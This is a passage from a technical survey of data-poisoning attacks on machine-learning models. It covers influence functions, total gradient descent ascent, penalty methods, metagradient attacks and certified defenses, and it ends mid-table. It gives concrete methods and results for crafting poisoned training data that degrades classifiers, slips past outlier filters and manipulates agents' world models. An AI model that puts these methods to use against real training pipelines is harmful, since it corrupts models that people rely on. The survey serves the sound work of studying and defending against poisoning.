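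The error goes the other way when a defender estimates the effect of removing a point. Starting from the model poisoned at x = 3, the influence function predicts that removing the point would raise w from 0.071 to 0.33, while retraining gives 0.8. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct this by dividing each point's estimated effect by 1 − h, which gives exactly 0.8 here. When they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from logistic regressions on images, emails and sounds, the ordinary estimate usually understated the effect and the rescaled one came close. The rescaled estimate was also much more accurate for mislabelled images they had planted in the data.

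The rescaled estimate can still be wrong when there are several poisoned points. With two identical points at x = 3, the trained w is −0.087. The estimate predicts that removing both would raise w to 0.23, but the true value is again 0.8. The estimate is too low because each copy makes the other look less important. Rubinstein and Hopkins's accuracy guarantee assumes that different points act on the model in nearly unrelated directions, an assumption an attacker can easily violate by repeating a point. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) traces the problem in ordinary influence functions to the first-order approximation, which adds up the effects of the points in a group.

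### Influence estimates on deep networks

The derivation assumes a convex loss and a fully trained model, and neural networks usually satisfy neither assumption. Koh and Liang tested the influence estimates on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the handwritten digits. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. They measured the actual changes by continuing to train the existing model without the image, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch with a new random seed.

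*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate influence estimates for small convolutional networks, frequent errors for the much deeper ResNet-50, and highly imprecise estimates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network's depth and width and the strength of the penalty all affected accuracy.

Some of this error comes from inverting the Hessian inaccurately. Wang and colleagues used a refined version of KFAC to speed up the Neumann series, cutting it from thousands of steps to hundreds. The rank correlation between their predictions and actual retraining results was about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. On a convolutional network, the correlation rose from 0.25 with the refined KFAC alone to 0.6 with the faster series and averaging. A correlation of 0.6 is useful for choosing candidate points,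 but too low for estimating damage without retraining.

The effect of removing one example may also be hard to measure because, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*, it is highly sensitive to randomness in training. They therefore removed whole groups of sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, and retrained small language models without them. On average, the sentences that influence functions ranked highest were relevant to what the model had learned, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

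These errors matter less for an attack that takes small steps and retrains between them, because it needs only the direction of the next step. Koh and Liang derived a second influence function for such attacks, which measures the effect of moving an existing point slightly and matches the implicit gradient. They used it for a targeted attack on a classifier of dogs and fish, retraining after every step. Changing one of the 1,800 training images, too slightly for a person to notice, reversed the prediction for 57% of the test images they attacked. Each of these test images had its own poisoned training set. However, they trained only the last layer of the network, so the inner problem was convex.

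### Total gradient descent ascent

Retraining after every step takes too long when the whole network has to learn. Lu and colleagues' attack, total gradient descent ascent, instead updates the poison P and the model θ in turn:

P ← P + η · (−MᵀH⁻¹g)

θ ← θ − η · G(θ, P)

G is the gradient of the training loss and η is a step size, which can differ between the two lines. The first line moves the poison along the hypergradient, using conjugate gradient to compute H⁻¹g. The second is an ordinary training step on the clean and poisoned data. By default, Lu and colleagues take 20 training steps for each change to the poison.

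The hypergradient is only approximate because the model never finishes training between updates. In the small example with the point at x = 1, the formula gives 0.087 at the clean model, w = 0.8, and approaches the correct 0.167 as w falls to 0.5. The first steps therefore go in the right direction but are too short.

Earlier attacks usually optimized poisoned points one at a time. Lu and colleagues train a second network that takes clean images and their labels and outputs poisoned images, leaving the labels unchanged. The chain rule extends the hypergradient from the poisoned images to this network's weights. The network can produce tens of thousands of poisoned images at once, and the running time does not grow with the poison fraction.

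They first train this generator to reproduce its input, so that the attack starts from realistic images. The attack lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network for handwritten digits by 1.11 points with this step and by 0.41 points without it. They conclude that poisoned images need to resemble real ones, although the search also had a worse starting point without this step, which could explain the difference.

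The table shows their results at a poison fraction of 3%, after retraining from scratch. The earlier attack is Muñoz-González and colleagues' for the digits and an adapted version of *MetaPoison* for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Earlier attack: points lost (hours) | Total gradient descent ascent: points lost (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 (27) | 2.79 (1.1) |
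| Digits, fully connected network | 98.04% | 0.37 (239) | 1.50 (15) |
| Digits, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 (2,153) | 1.11 (75) |
| Photographs, convolutional network | 69.44% | 1.13 (35) | 4.29 (42) |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 2.05 (108) | 5.54 (162) |

The drops in accuracy are small in percentage points, but the attack roughly doubled the errors made by ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, and more than doubled those made by the convolutional network for digits. *MetaPoison* was designed for targeted attacks, so it is a weak comparison. On the photographs, Lu and colleagues needed eight graphics processors. They attacked ResNet-18 by splitting the data into eight parts and running the attack separately on each.

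Optimizing the poison more accurately strengthened the attack. With 20 poison updates per training step, the fully connected network lost 1.71 points instead of 1.50, but this took ten times the computation. The attack at 3% is therefore not the worst case, and later attacks that differentiate through whole training runs do considerably more damage.

### Penalties instead of second derivatives

Another group of methods needs no Hessian at all. Write T(P, θ) for the learner's training loss, penalty included, and φ(P) for its lowest value over all θ. The function φ is called the value function. The gap T(P, θ) − φ(P) is never negative, and it is zero only if θ solves the training problem. A penalty method subtracts a multiple of this gap from the attacker's objective:

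maximize L(V, θ) − ρ[T(P, θ) − φ(P)] over P and θ

When ρ is large, the attacker gains little from any model that training would not return. Computing the gradient with respect to P takes only first derivatives. A small change in P shifts the trained model, but the training loss is flat at its minimum, so that shift has no first-order effect on φ.

In the small example with x = 1 and ρ = 10, the trained model has w = 0.5, and the best w for the penalized objective is 0.4915. The derivative of the training loss with respect to x is w(wx + 1), which is 0.7500 at w = 0.5 and 0.7331 at w = 0.4915. Multiplying the difference by ρ gives 0.169, close to the exact hypergradient of 0.167. The method replaces the second derivatives with the difference between first derivatives at the trained model and at a model shifted slightly in the attacker's favour.

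A larger ρ can make the approximation more accurate. At x = 3, where the true clean loss is 0.431, ρ = 1 gives w = 0 and a clean loss of 0.5, while ρ = 10 gives a loss of 0.437. But a very large ρ magnifies any error in the difference between two nearly equal derivatives, and unfinished training always leaves some error.

BOME, a method from 2022, adjusts the multiplier at every step so that the gap keeps shrinking. It estimates φ by training a copy of the model for a few steps. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a method of this kind against agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. The attacker alters a small share of the world model's fine-tuning data to lower the agent's reward.

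Hu and colleagues found it intractable to optimize the data directly through both fine-tuning and planning, so they split the attack into two stages. The first uses the BOME-style method to search for a harmful world model that still predicts fairly accurately. The inner problem is finding the agent's best policy under that world model, and the value function avoids differentiating through that step. The second stage alters the data so that fine-tuning moves toward the harmful model. The attack substantially reduced performance on simulated control tasks, mostly in tests where the attacker knew the world model's initial weights and training loss. The results support using value functions to choose a target model, but not to optimize the poisoned data, because the second stage uses a different method.

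### Comparing the approximations

Liao and colleagues compared four poisoning methods: total gradient descent ascent with its original Hessian calculation, the same method with KFAC, BOME, and simple label flipping. They used a poison fraction of 3% and averaged the results over five runs.

| Data and model | Hessian: points lost (hours) | KFAC: points lost (hours) | BOME: points lost (hours) | Flipped labels: points lost |
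|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 2.78 (0.7) | 5.40 (0.4) | 2.22 (0.4) | 1.52 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 1.48 (7.3) | 3.99 (3.2) | 1.63 (3.0) | 0.05 |
| Photographs, convolutional network | 2.04 (21.5) | 3.44 (6.2) | 2.15 (5.9) | 0.17 |

KFAC did the most damage in every case and took about as long as BOME. Surprisingly, a cruder description of curvature gave a stronger attack. Negative curvature cannot explain why the original version did worse in logistic regression, where the loss is convex. More likely, conjugate gradient stopped too early, noisy batches made it inaccurate, or the damping and step sizes suited KFAC better. In a separate experiment on weighting mislabelled training data, Liao and colleagues found that KFAC's advantage over conjugate gradient was usually largest with small batches, which fits the noisy-batch explanation.

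The size of the accuracy drop depends heavily on the setup. Lu and colleagues had used the original method to lower the accuracy of a similar convolutional network by 4.29 points, more than KFAC did in the newer study. The newer study used a network that was less accurate before poisoning, at 64.3%, and a generator that started from random noise instead of real images.

A simpler attack can also beat all of these approximations when the attacker controls the whole training set. Liao and colleagues tested this by slightly changing every CIFAR-10 training image, as an owner might do to stop others from learning from the data. ResNet-18 reached 92.4% accuracy when trained on the unchanged images. The changes lowered this to 78.2% with conjugate gradient, 48.1% with BOME and 42.3% with KFAC, which took 3.8 hours. Error minimization lowered it to 32.7% in less than half an hour, without solving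 a bilevel program. This method makes the altered images so easy to fit that a model learns little else from them.

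## Differentiating through the steps of training

The implicit gradient and its approximations assume that G(θ, P) = 0, which holds only once training has converged, and neural network training usually stops earlier. An attacker can avoid this assumption by treating training as a sequence of small updates, each a differentiable function of the data and the previous parameters. Differentiating through the whole sequence gives the unrolled gradient, which needs no inverse Hessian and is exact no matter when training stops.

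### The recurrence

Suppose the learner starts from parameters θ₀ and takes T steps of gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · G(θₜ, P)

The poison affects θₜ₊₁ directly, through G, and indirectly, through the earlier updates that produced θₜ. Write Dₜ for the derivative of θₜ with respect to P. The chain rule gives

Dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)Dₜ − ηMₜ

Here Hₜ is the Hessian and Mₜ holds the mixed derivatives, both evaluated at θₜ. D₀ is zero because the starting parameters do not depend on the poison.

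In the small example with the poisoned point at x = 1, H is 6 and M is 2w + 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at w = 0, the recurrence gives these values:

| Training steps | w | dw/dx | Hypergradient of the clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.100 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.420 | −0.200 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.468 | −0.264 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.495 | −0.317 | 0.160 |
| Complete training | 0.500 | −0.333 | 0.167 |

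Computing Dₜ alongside training is called forward mode. Dₜ has one entry for every pair of a model parameter and a poisoned feature, which is too many for a neural network. A thousand small color photographs have about three million pixel values, so Dₜ would be about three million times the size of the model.

Reverse mode avoids this by multiplying the same terms in the opposite order. It needs only one vector, a, which has one entry per model parameter and holds the derivative of the final clean loss with respect to the parameters at the current step.

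1. Train for T steps and keep every θₜ.
2. Set a to the gradient of the clean loss at θ_T, and set a running total h to zero.
3. Go through the steps from last to first. At each one, subtract ηMₜᵀa from h, then replace a with a − ηHₜa.

At the end, h is the hypergradient. For three steps in the small example, a starts at −0.532, and the updates add 0.0979, 0.0340 and 0.0085 to h, for a total of 0.140, as in the table. The matrices appear only in products with a, so the time grows in proportion to T, as it does for training itself. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) compares the two modes' time and memory requirements and recommends forward mode for adjusting training settings during training.

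### Truncation

To save time and memory, many attackers differentiate through far fewer steps than the learner will take. In the small example, one step gives a derivative of −0.1, less than a third of the value for complete training. This derivative is correct if the learner stops after one step, but if training continues, it omits the poisoned point's effect on all the later updates.

Starting from a trained model reduces this bias. If the model is already at w = 0.5, differentiating through one, two and three further steps gives −0.2, −0.28 and −0.312. This is the same calculation as the Neumann series.

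With one parameter, truncation makes the hypergradient too small but leaves its sign correct. With many parameters, it can also change the hypergradient's direction because, like a short Neumann series, it misses most of the response in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Starting from a trained model, truncation captures a share 1 − (1 − ηc)ᵀ of the full response in a direction with curvature c, where η is the step size and the exponent T is the number of steps. With η = 0.1 and T = 100, that share is only 1% for a curvature of 0.001.

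If the learner also takes only 100 steps, however, the model does respond that little in the flat direction, and the error is in the implicit gradient. Truncation biases the result only when the attacker's search uses fewer steps than the learner's training.

### Running training backwards

Reverse mode needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) gave the example of a one-gigabyte model that receives tens of thousands of updates, so storing its history would take tens of terabytes. They proposed recomputing the earlier parameters during the backward pass by running training in reverse. They wanted to tune settings such as step sizes, but pointed out that the training data can be treated as settings too.

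The small example shows why this is difficult. At x = 1, each update turns w into 0.4w + 0.3, so subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.4 recovers the previous weight. But the division also multiplies any rounding error by 2.5. After 40 steps, training has shrunk the difference between any two starting weights by a factor of about 10¹⁶, which is roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the starting weight can no longer be recovered. Maclaurin and colleagues call this a deep problem because an optimizer is supposed to bring different starting points to the same solution, and so has to discard information.

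They used gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a velocity v as well as the parameters:

v ← γv − (1 − γ) · gradient

θ ← θ + αv

Subtracting αv undoes the second line and gives the previous parameters. Recovering the previous velocity then requires the gradient at those parameters and a division by γ. With γ = 0.9, 200 such divisions multiply a rounding error by 1.4 billion, and Maclaurin and colleagues found that simple reversal failed completely.

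They solved this by storing the velocities and parameters as whole numbers and saving the remainder that each multiplication by γ would otherwise discard. With γ = 0.9, this takes about 0.15 bits per number at each step instead of 32, which reduces memory use by a factor of 200. With γ = 0.98, the factor is about 1,000. The method requires momentum because reversing a step means dividing by γ, which is zero without momentum.

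### Back-gradient optimization

Muñoz-González and colleagues applied this idea to data poisoning in 2017, in an attack they called back-gradient optimization. They shortened training, to between 60 and 200 steps in most experiments, and used plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. They moved one poisoned point at a time and kept its label fixed.

They describe this kind of gradient descent as exactly reversible, but the reversal in their published algorithm is approximate. It adds back the gradient at the later parameters, although the original update used the gradient at the earlier ones. In the small example, reversing the steps from w = 0.468 gives 0.449, 0.418 and 0.369, while the true earlier weights were 0.42, 0.3 and 0. The resulting hypergradient is 0.159 instead of 0.140, which happens to be closer to the value for complete training, 0.167. The approximation is generally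 better when the steps are small.

Their first tests used the Spambase emails and a collection of 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless applications. In each test, they trained on 100 examples, added as many as 20 poisoned ones, and averaged over ten random splits of the data. When 15% of the training data was poisoned, the error on Spambase rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a neural network with ten hidden neurons. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

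Poison made for one linear classifier harmed the other almost as much as it harmed its target. It harmed the network less, but still noticeably. Poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

They attacked a logistic regression trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. With fewer than 6% of the images poisoned, its error almost doubled. Random wrong labels increased the error much less.

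They then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, using only the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 clean ones raised its error slightly, but not significantly. The same attack on a logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, while random wrong labels raised it only to 2.1%. Poisoned images made for the logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

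Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seem more resilient to poisoning, but called the evidence preliminary. Their experiment doesn't show whether the network was resilient or the search for poison points was poor. It used very little poison, and optimizing points one at a time can miss attacks that depend on their combined effect. Lu and colleagues later did about twelve times as much damage to a convolutional network for digits as this method did, which suggests that the poor search accounted for much of the apparent resilience.

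The approach is still used for smaller models. In their attacks on regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues restart the model before every change to the poison. They then use reverse-mode differentiation through a fixed number of training steps to compute gradients for the poison's labels as well as its features.

### Short unrolls over many models

In 2020, *MetaPoison* differentiated through only two training steps. It estimated that differentiating through a complete training run in its setting would have required about 100,000 steps. The attack was mainly targeted and clean-label.

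An attacker does not know the learner's random starting parameters or the order of the training data, so an accurate hypergradient for one network can produce poison that works only on that network. *MetaPoison* therefore used 24 networks at different stages of training. For each update to the poison, it copied every network, trained each copy for two steps on poisoned data, and averaged the attacker's loss over all the copies. It then trained the original networks a little further on clean data, restarting each one from new random parameters once its training ended.

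Tests of the method's separate parts supported this reasoning. Poison made with a single network was ineffective, and the success rate rose with the number of networks, leveling off at about 24. Restarting the networks raised success from 51% to 60%. One training step was too few, but two to nine worked about equally well, and twelve was slightly better. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of trials, depending on the network and the classes.

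The loss two steps ahead still predicted the final result poorly. It stopped improving after about 25 updates to the poison, while the success rate on newly trained networks kept rising for up to 200 updates. The search was also far from optimal, since 500 images picked at random from 5,000 optimized together worked better than a set of 500 optimized on its own.

The method was much weaker as an indiscriminate attack, adding only a few percentage points of error. *MetaPoison* suggests this is because the poison must affect many images at once. Making only small changes to correctly labeled images also limits the damage an attacker can do. The result did not show whether a more complete hypergradient would do better.

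### Checkpoints and REPLAY

Another way to save memory is checkpointing, which stores the parameters at only some of the steps and retrains from the nearest earlier stored step to recover the others. Maclaurin and colleagues rejected it in 2015 because they expected it to need too much memory for large networks. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), by Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, made it practical by nesting the checkpoints. Engstrom and colleagues call the hypergradient a metagradient and their algorithm REPLAY.

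Suppose training takes 1,000 steps, and each stage of REPLAY divides a stretch of training into ten parts.

1. During training, save the model's state every 100 steps, starting with step 0.
2. Go back to step 900 and retrain from there, saving the state every ten steps.
3. Go back to step 990, retrain from there, and save every state.
4. Apply reverse mode to the last ten steps, discard their states, and do the same for the ten steps before them.
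5. After finishing a stretch of 100 steps, move to the previous one.

This method never stores more than 28 states at once, instead of 1,000. It takes 2,800 ordinary training steps, including the 1,000 in the original run. In general, for a run of T steps, dividing each stretch into k parts requires storing about k · logₖT states and running the training about logₖT times. For a million steps and k = 10, that means about 55 states and six runs. Each repetition has to reproduce the original run exactly, with the same data order and random numbers.

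The backward pass requires extra computation. Engstrom and colleagues say that differentiating through a gradient calculation takes two to three times as many operations as the calculation itself. Their software also needed 32-bit arithmetic and could not use some of the specialized code that speeds up normal training. They describe the total computation as considerably more than training once requires, while *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes it as comparable to that of training. An attacker has to repeat this computation for every update to the poison.

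### When an exact gradient is useless

REPLAY computes the derivative of the whole training run, up to rounding error. But a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, and in ordinary network training it may give no information about the effect of changes large enough to matter.

A model with one weight can show this. Let the training loss be w⁴ − w², which has its minima at about −0.71 and 0.71. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent settles at one of them, and near the minimum each step shrinks any small shift in w by 40%. With a step size of 1, each update replaces w with 3w − 4w³. If w is the sine of some angle, the new weight is the sine of three times that angle, so the weight stays between −1 and 1. It never settles, except from a few special starting points. A small shift triples at each step on average, so after 20 steps it has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion.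 The derivative through these steps is correct, but it predicts the result only for changes far smaller than the smallest possible change to a pixel.

Maclaurin and colleagues saw the same behavior in a network with two hidden layers trained for 50 steps. At high step sizes, the hypergradient was no use for predicting how the final loss would respond to a moderate change. They therefore started from small step sizes and stopped the search when the hypergradients began to grow. An attacker cannot choose the learner's step size, so they can apply this remedy only to their own copy of the model.

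Engstrom and colleagues measure the problem with a quantity they call metasmoothness. Choose a direction v in which to change the data, and a step length s. Train one model on the original data, a second on data moved by s in that direction, and a third on data moved by 2s. Each parameter then has two changes, from the first model to the second and from the second to the third. Metasmoothness is

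S = Σ cᵢ · sign(first change in θᵢ) · sign(second change in θᵢ)

The weight cᵢ is the size of parameter i's total change between the first and third models, divided by the sum of these sizes over all parameters. S is 1 if every parameter keeps moving in the same direction, and −1 if every parameter reverses direction.

In the small example with complete training, moving x from 1 to 2 to 3 takes w from 0.5 to 0.222 to 0.071, so S is 1. Moving x from −3 to −1.1 to 0.8 takes w from 0.5 to 0.821 to 0.567, so S is −1. A hypergradient computed at x = −3 would correctly predict the start of this path but not the end. S therefore depends on the step length as well as the training procedure.

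Computing S takes three training runs and no hypergradients, so researchers can use it to compare training procedures quickly. For the poisoning test, Engstrom and colleagues made several changes to a convolutional network:

- They replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighboring values, with average pooling.
- They moved batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, so that it came before each activation function instead of after it.
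- They divided the output of the last layer by ten.

A small change to an image can switch which value max pooling keeps, which can't happen with average pooling. On clean data, the altered network was about 92% accurate, compared with 92.8% for the standard one.

*MAGIC* (2025) also supports the claim that these gradients can predict the results of retraining. It uses metagradients to predict how removing training examples changes a model's outputs, and reports nearly exact predictions, much better than those from the influence functions in the previous section. However, removing clean examples is a different change from altering the pixels of poisoned ones.

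### The test on CIFAR-10

In the CIFAR-10 test mentioned in the first section, the attacker replaced 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5%, starting from their original versions. Engstrom and colleagues set aside another 10,000 images for validation and 10,000 for testing. Each update to the poison had four stages:

1. Shuffle the training data and train a new network from random parameters, going through the data 12 times.
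2. Use REPLAY to compute the hypergradient of the loss on a random batch of validation images.
3. Move every poisoned value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any values outside the permitted range to it.

Restarting with new random parameters and a new data order keeps the poison from depending on one particular run, as *MetaPoison*'s many networks do. The search ran for roughly 800 updates and left the altered network less accurate than a single-layer network that reached 83.3% when trained on clean data. The paper gives the altered network's clean accuracy as 92.4% in its setup description and 92.0% in its results.

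| Attack and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after poisoning | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cancelling, altered network | 92.0% | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| Metagradients, altered network | 92.0% | 78.1% | 13.9 |
| Metagradients, same poison in standard training | 92.8% | 82.6% | 10.2 |

The result is strong evidence that earlier attacks on networks had small effects partly because their searches were weak. The poison more than doubled the standard network's error, from 7.2% to 17.4%, even though the attacker had optimized it for a different network. Maclaurin and colleagues had warned that optimizing many numbers against a small validation set can overfit it, and this attack optimized about three million pixel values against 10,000 images. The damage still carried over to separate test images, so the poison did not just exploit peculiarities of the validation images.

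The comparison with Gradient Cancelling, which first picks a bad model and then looks for data that would produce it, is less conclusive. The test shows only that Gradient Cancelling does badly when pixel values must be valid, a restriction it was not designed for. This restriction is realistic for an attacker who has to supply ordinary image files, but it does not apply to one who can supply feature values directly. The test does not show which method would work better in that case.

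Engstrom and colleagues did not report how Gradient Cancelling affects the standard network, so the table compares the two attacks only on a network they had altered to suit metagradients. The metagradient attack optimized the labels of the poisoned images as well as their pixels, and the reported accuracies do not show how much damage came from each. The two attacks also used different amounts of computation, because the metagradient attack trained a new network for every update.

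Total gradient descent ascent would have been another useful comparison. Lu and colleagues used it to lower the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 5.54 points with a poison fraction of 3%. The metagradient attack did more damage with slightly less poison, but it replaced clean images instead of adding to them, and the networks and training procedures differed. A direct test would have to hold these constant.

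The attacker also knew all the clean training data and, except for the changes that made the network smoother, how the learner would train. The attack did 3.7 points less damage to the standard network than to the altered one, which measures the effect of one fairly small mismatch. It does not show how well the attack would work against a learner that used a very different network or filtered its data.

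It is also unclear whether the attack would work on much larger models. Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters, but to select useful training data rather than to poison it. An attack that needs hundreds of updates would take many times more computation. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reduces the computation needed for a similar data-selection method by differentiating through segments of training instead of the whole run. An attacker could try the same, but this would probably reintroduce some of the truncation bias that REPLAY was meant to avoid.

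## Min-max relaxations and data filters

A hypergradient shows an attacker how to improve an attack, but a search that follows it cannot rule out a much worse attack elsewhere. One relaxation of the bilevel program produces both an attack and a ceiling on what any attack can do. It replaces the attacker's objective with the learner's own training loss. As before, T(P, θ) is the training loss on the clean and poisoned data, penalty included, and φ(P) is its lowest value over all θ. The relaxed problem is

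maximize φ(P) over P in F

or, written out,

max over P in F of min over θ of T(P, θ)

This min-max problem is the zero-sum version of the game between attacker and learner. Computing its gradient requires only first derivatives, as in the penalty methods.

### The relaxed problem in the small example

With one poisoned point between −3 and 3, training leaves a loss of

φ(x) = ½[5 − (4 − x)²/(5 + x²)]

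This is highest at x = 3, where it is 2.464. If the learner moves first instead, the attacker replies with the worst point for the chosen w. For positive w that point is always x = 3, and the total loss is 7w² − w + 2.5. The learner minimizes this loss at w = 1/14, where it is again 2.464. The order of play makes no difference here, although it matters a lot in the bilevel program.

At x = 3 the clean loss is 0.431 per point, or 1.72 for all four points. The relaxed value of 2.464 is therefore a valid upper bound, but it is 43% too high. The relaxation still finds the most harmful point in this range, but in a wider range it would stop at x = 4, like the zero-sum attacker described earlier.

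### Why the relaxed value is a ceiling

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered a learner who removes every point outside F and then trains on the rest. For the trained model θ̂, their argument runs:

loss on new data ≈ L(C, θ̂) ≤ L(C, θ̂) + L(P, θ̂) ≤ T(P, θ̂) = φ(P)

Here the loss on new data is scaled to the size of C. Since φ(P) cannot exceed the relaxed value, the damage cannot exceed it either, provided each step holds.

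Squared, hinge and logistic losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned points cannot lower the total. The ceiling therefore remains valid, but it is loose when the model fits those points badly. In the small example, the poisoned point accounts for 0.74 of the 2.464. A filter that kept x between −1 and 1 would lower the ceiling to 1.75 and the worst clean loss to 0.5, making the ceiling 3.5 times the worst clean loss.

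The approximation at the start fails if the model overfits. In the earlier example of a word that appears in no clean training email, one poisoned email raised the loss on a new email containing the word to about 1.8. The relaxed ceiling is only 0.62 per clean email, because the damage doesn't show up in the clean training data.

To limit this error, Steinhardt and colleagues cap the length of the parameter vector at some ρ. If no input is longer than R, and n is the number of clean examples, then with probability 1 − δ the average training loss and the expected loss on new data differ by at most

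ρR[√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))]

This holds for every permitted model at once, so it covers whichever one the attacker induces. A hinge loss can reach zero only if ρR is at least 1. With ρR = 1, 13,007 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.03, and it grows in proportion to ρR.

The argument also assumes that the filter keeps all the clean data. If a filter dropped three of the four clean points in the small example, the poisoned point would pull w to −0.18, and the loss on the original four points would be 2.79, above the supposed ceiling. If it dropped two, the loss would be 2.35. Steinhardt and colleagues expect little harm unless the filter removes important points, but they set their thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each of their filters discarded about 30% of it.

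Finally, the upper bound holds only if training reaches the lowest loss. With a nonconvex model, an attacker might push training into a bad local minimum where the loss exceeds φ(P).

### Computing the ceiling by online learning

Any fixed model θ gives a ceiling. Whatever the poison, training does at least as well as θ would, and θ does no worse than it would if all the poison sat at its worst feasible point. Finding a good ceiling therefore means finding a model with a low worst-case loss. Steinhardt and colleagues do this in rounds, one for each poisoned point:

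1. Find the feasible point, including its label, with the highest loss under the current model.
2. Add the clean loss to the loss of placing all the poison there. Keep the total if it is the lowest ceiling so far.
3. Add the point to the attack.
4. Change the model slightly to lower its loss on the clean data and on this point.

In the small example, starting from the clean model and taking gradient steps of size 0.05, the ceiling falls quickly:

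| Round | w | Ceiling on the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 6.18 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 2.47 |
| Limit | 0.071 | 2.464 |

The procedure is a form of online learning, in which a learner faces a new loss in every round. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight, which here is the model that training on the finished attack would produce. The gap between the lowest ceiling and the training loss that the attack achieves is therefore at most the average regret per round. For convex losses, this average shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, so an attack with enough poisoned points is nearly optimal for the relaxed problem. The gap between the relaxed value and the clean loss does not shrink in this way.

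### Ceilings for four data sets

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the min-max relaxation to support vector machines protected by two filters. The sphere filter removes points too far from the average of their class. The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. In the first tests, both filters used the true averages, which no real learner has. If an attack succeeds against these ideal filters, real ones are unlikely to stop it.

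Two of the data sets contained images. One had 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, and the other, Dogfish, had 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. At a poison fraction of 30%, the upper bounds on the error rate were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. An upper bound on the hinge loss also bounds the error rate, because every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1. None of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%.

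Except at small poison fractions, the models fitted the poison almost perfectly, so adding the poison's loss made little difference on these data. The candidate attack did more damage than flipped labels or gradient ascent on the test loss. Gradient ascent seemed to get stuck in local optima. Mei and Zhu later told Steinhardt and colleagues that the convexity result described earlier was wrong, so their attack on the support vector machine can get stuck too.

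The other two data sets were 4,137 emails from the company Enron and 25,000 film reviews from the website IMDB, with word counts as features. Word counts have to be whole numbers. Ignoring this requirement keeps the ceiling valid but raises it, and rounding to whole numbers weakens the attack, so a wide gap remained between the ceiling and the attack's result. Still, with a poison fraction of 3%, the attack raised the error on the reviews from 12% to 23%, despite the ideal filter. The reviews have 89,527 features, many of them irrelevant to the classification, which gives the attacker many ways to create poisoned data that passes the filter.

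### When the poison moves the filter

A real filter has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poison. F then depends on P, so the attacker can change the filter as well as the model. At poison fractions up to 5%, the ceiling on training loss for the digits stayed low, at no more than 0.12. At 30%, an attack raised the test error from 1% to 40%, above the 7% ceiling for the ideal filter. On Dogfish the error rose from 1% to 22%. The poison shifted one class average, which rotated the slab and let in points that the original filter would have rejected.

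The guarantee also weakens, because a mixture of two attacks that each pass the filter may not pass it. The duality argument then fails, and the ceiling may stay well above the damage the best attack can do. Computing the ceiling also requires finding the worst set of poisoned points jointly. Steinhardt and colleagues show that four points are enough for their filters, and find their positions by convex optimization. But they choose how much poison to put at each point by random sampling, which can miss the worst case and make the ceiling too low.

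Computing even the more reliable upper bounds requires the clean data, which a learner under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues present them as a way to compare filters on known data sets at the design stage.

### Filters as constraints

The follow-up by Koh and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker can do who plans for the filter from the start. A filter gives each point a score s for how unusual it looks, and removes points whose score exceeds a threshold τ. The score depends on quantities β, such as class averages, that the filter estimates from all the data. The attacker's problem is the original bilevel program with one more constraint:

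s(x, y; β) ≤ τ for every poisoned point, with β estimated from C ∪ P

This formulation assumes that the filter removes no clean points. Holding β fixed turns the filter into an ordinary feasible set, and the attacker can update β between searches. They tested five filters:

| Filter | Removes points that are |
|---|---|
| Distance | far from their class average |
| Slab | far from it along the line between the class averages |
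| Loss | badly fitted by a model trained on all the data |
| Subspace | far from the few directions in which the data vary most |
| Nearest neighbours | far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Each filter removed 5% of the training data from each class. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and scored an attack by its result against the filter that worked best, since an attacker may not know which one the learner uses. These are the results for support vector machines at a poison fraction of 3%:

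| Data | Attack | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
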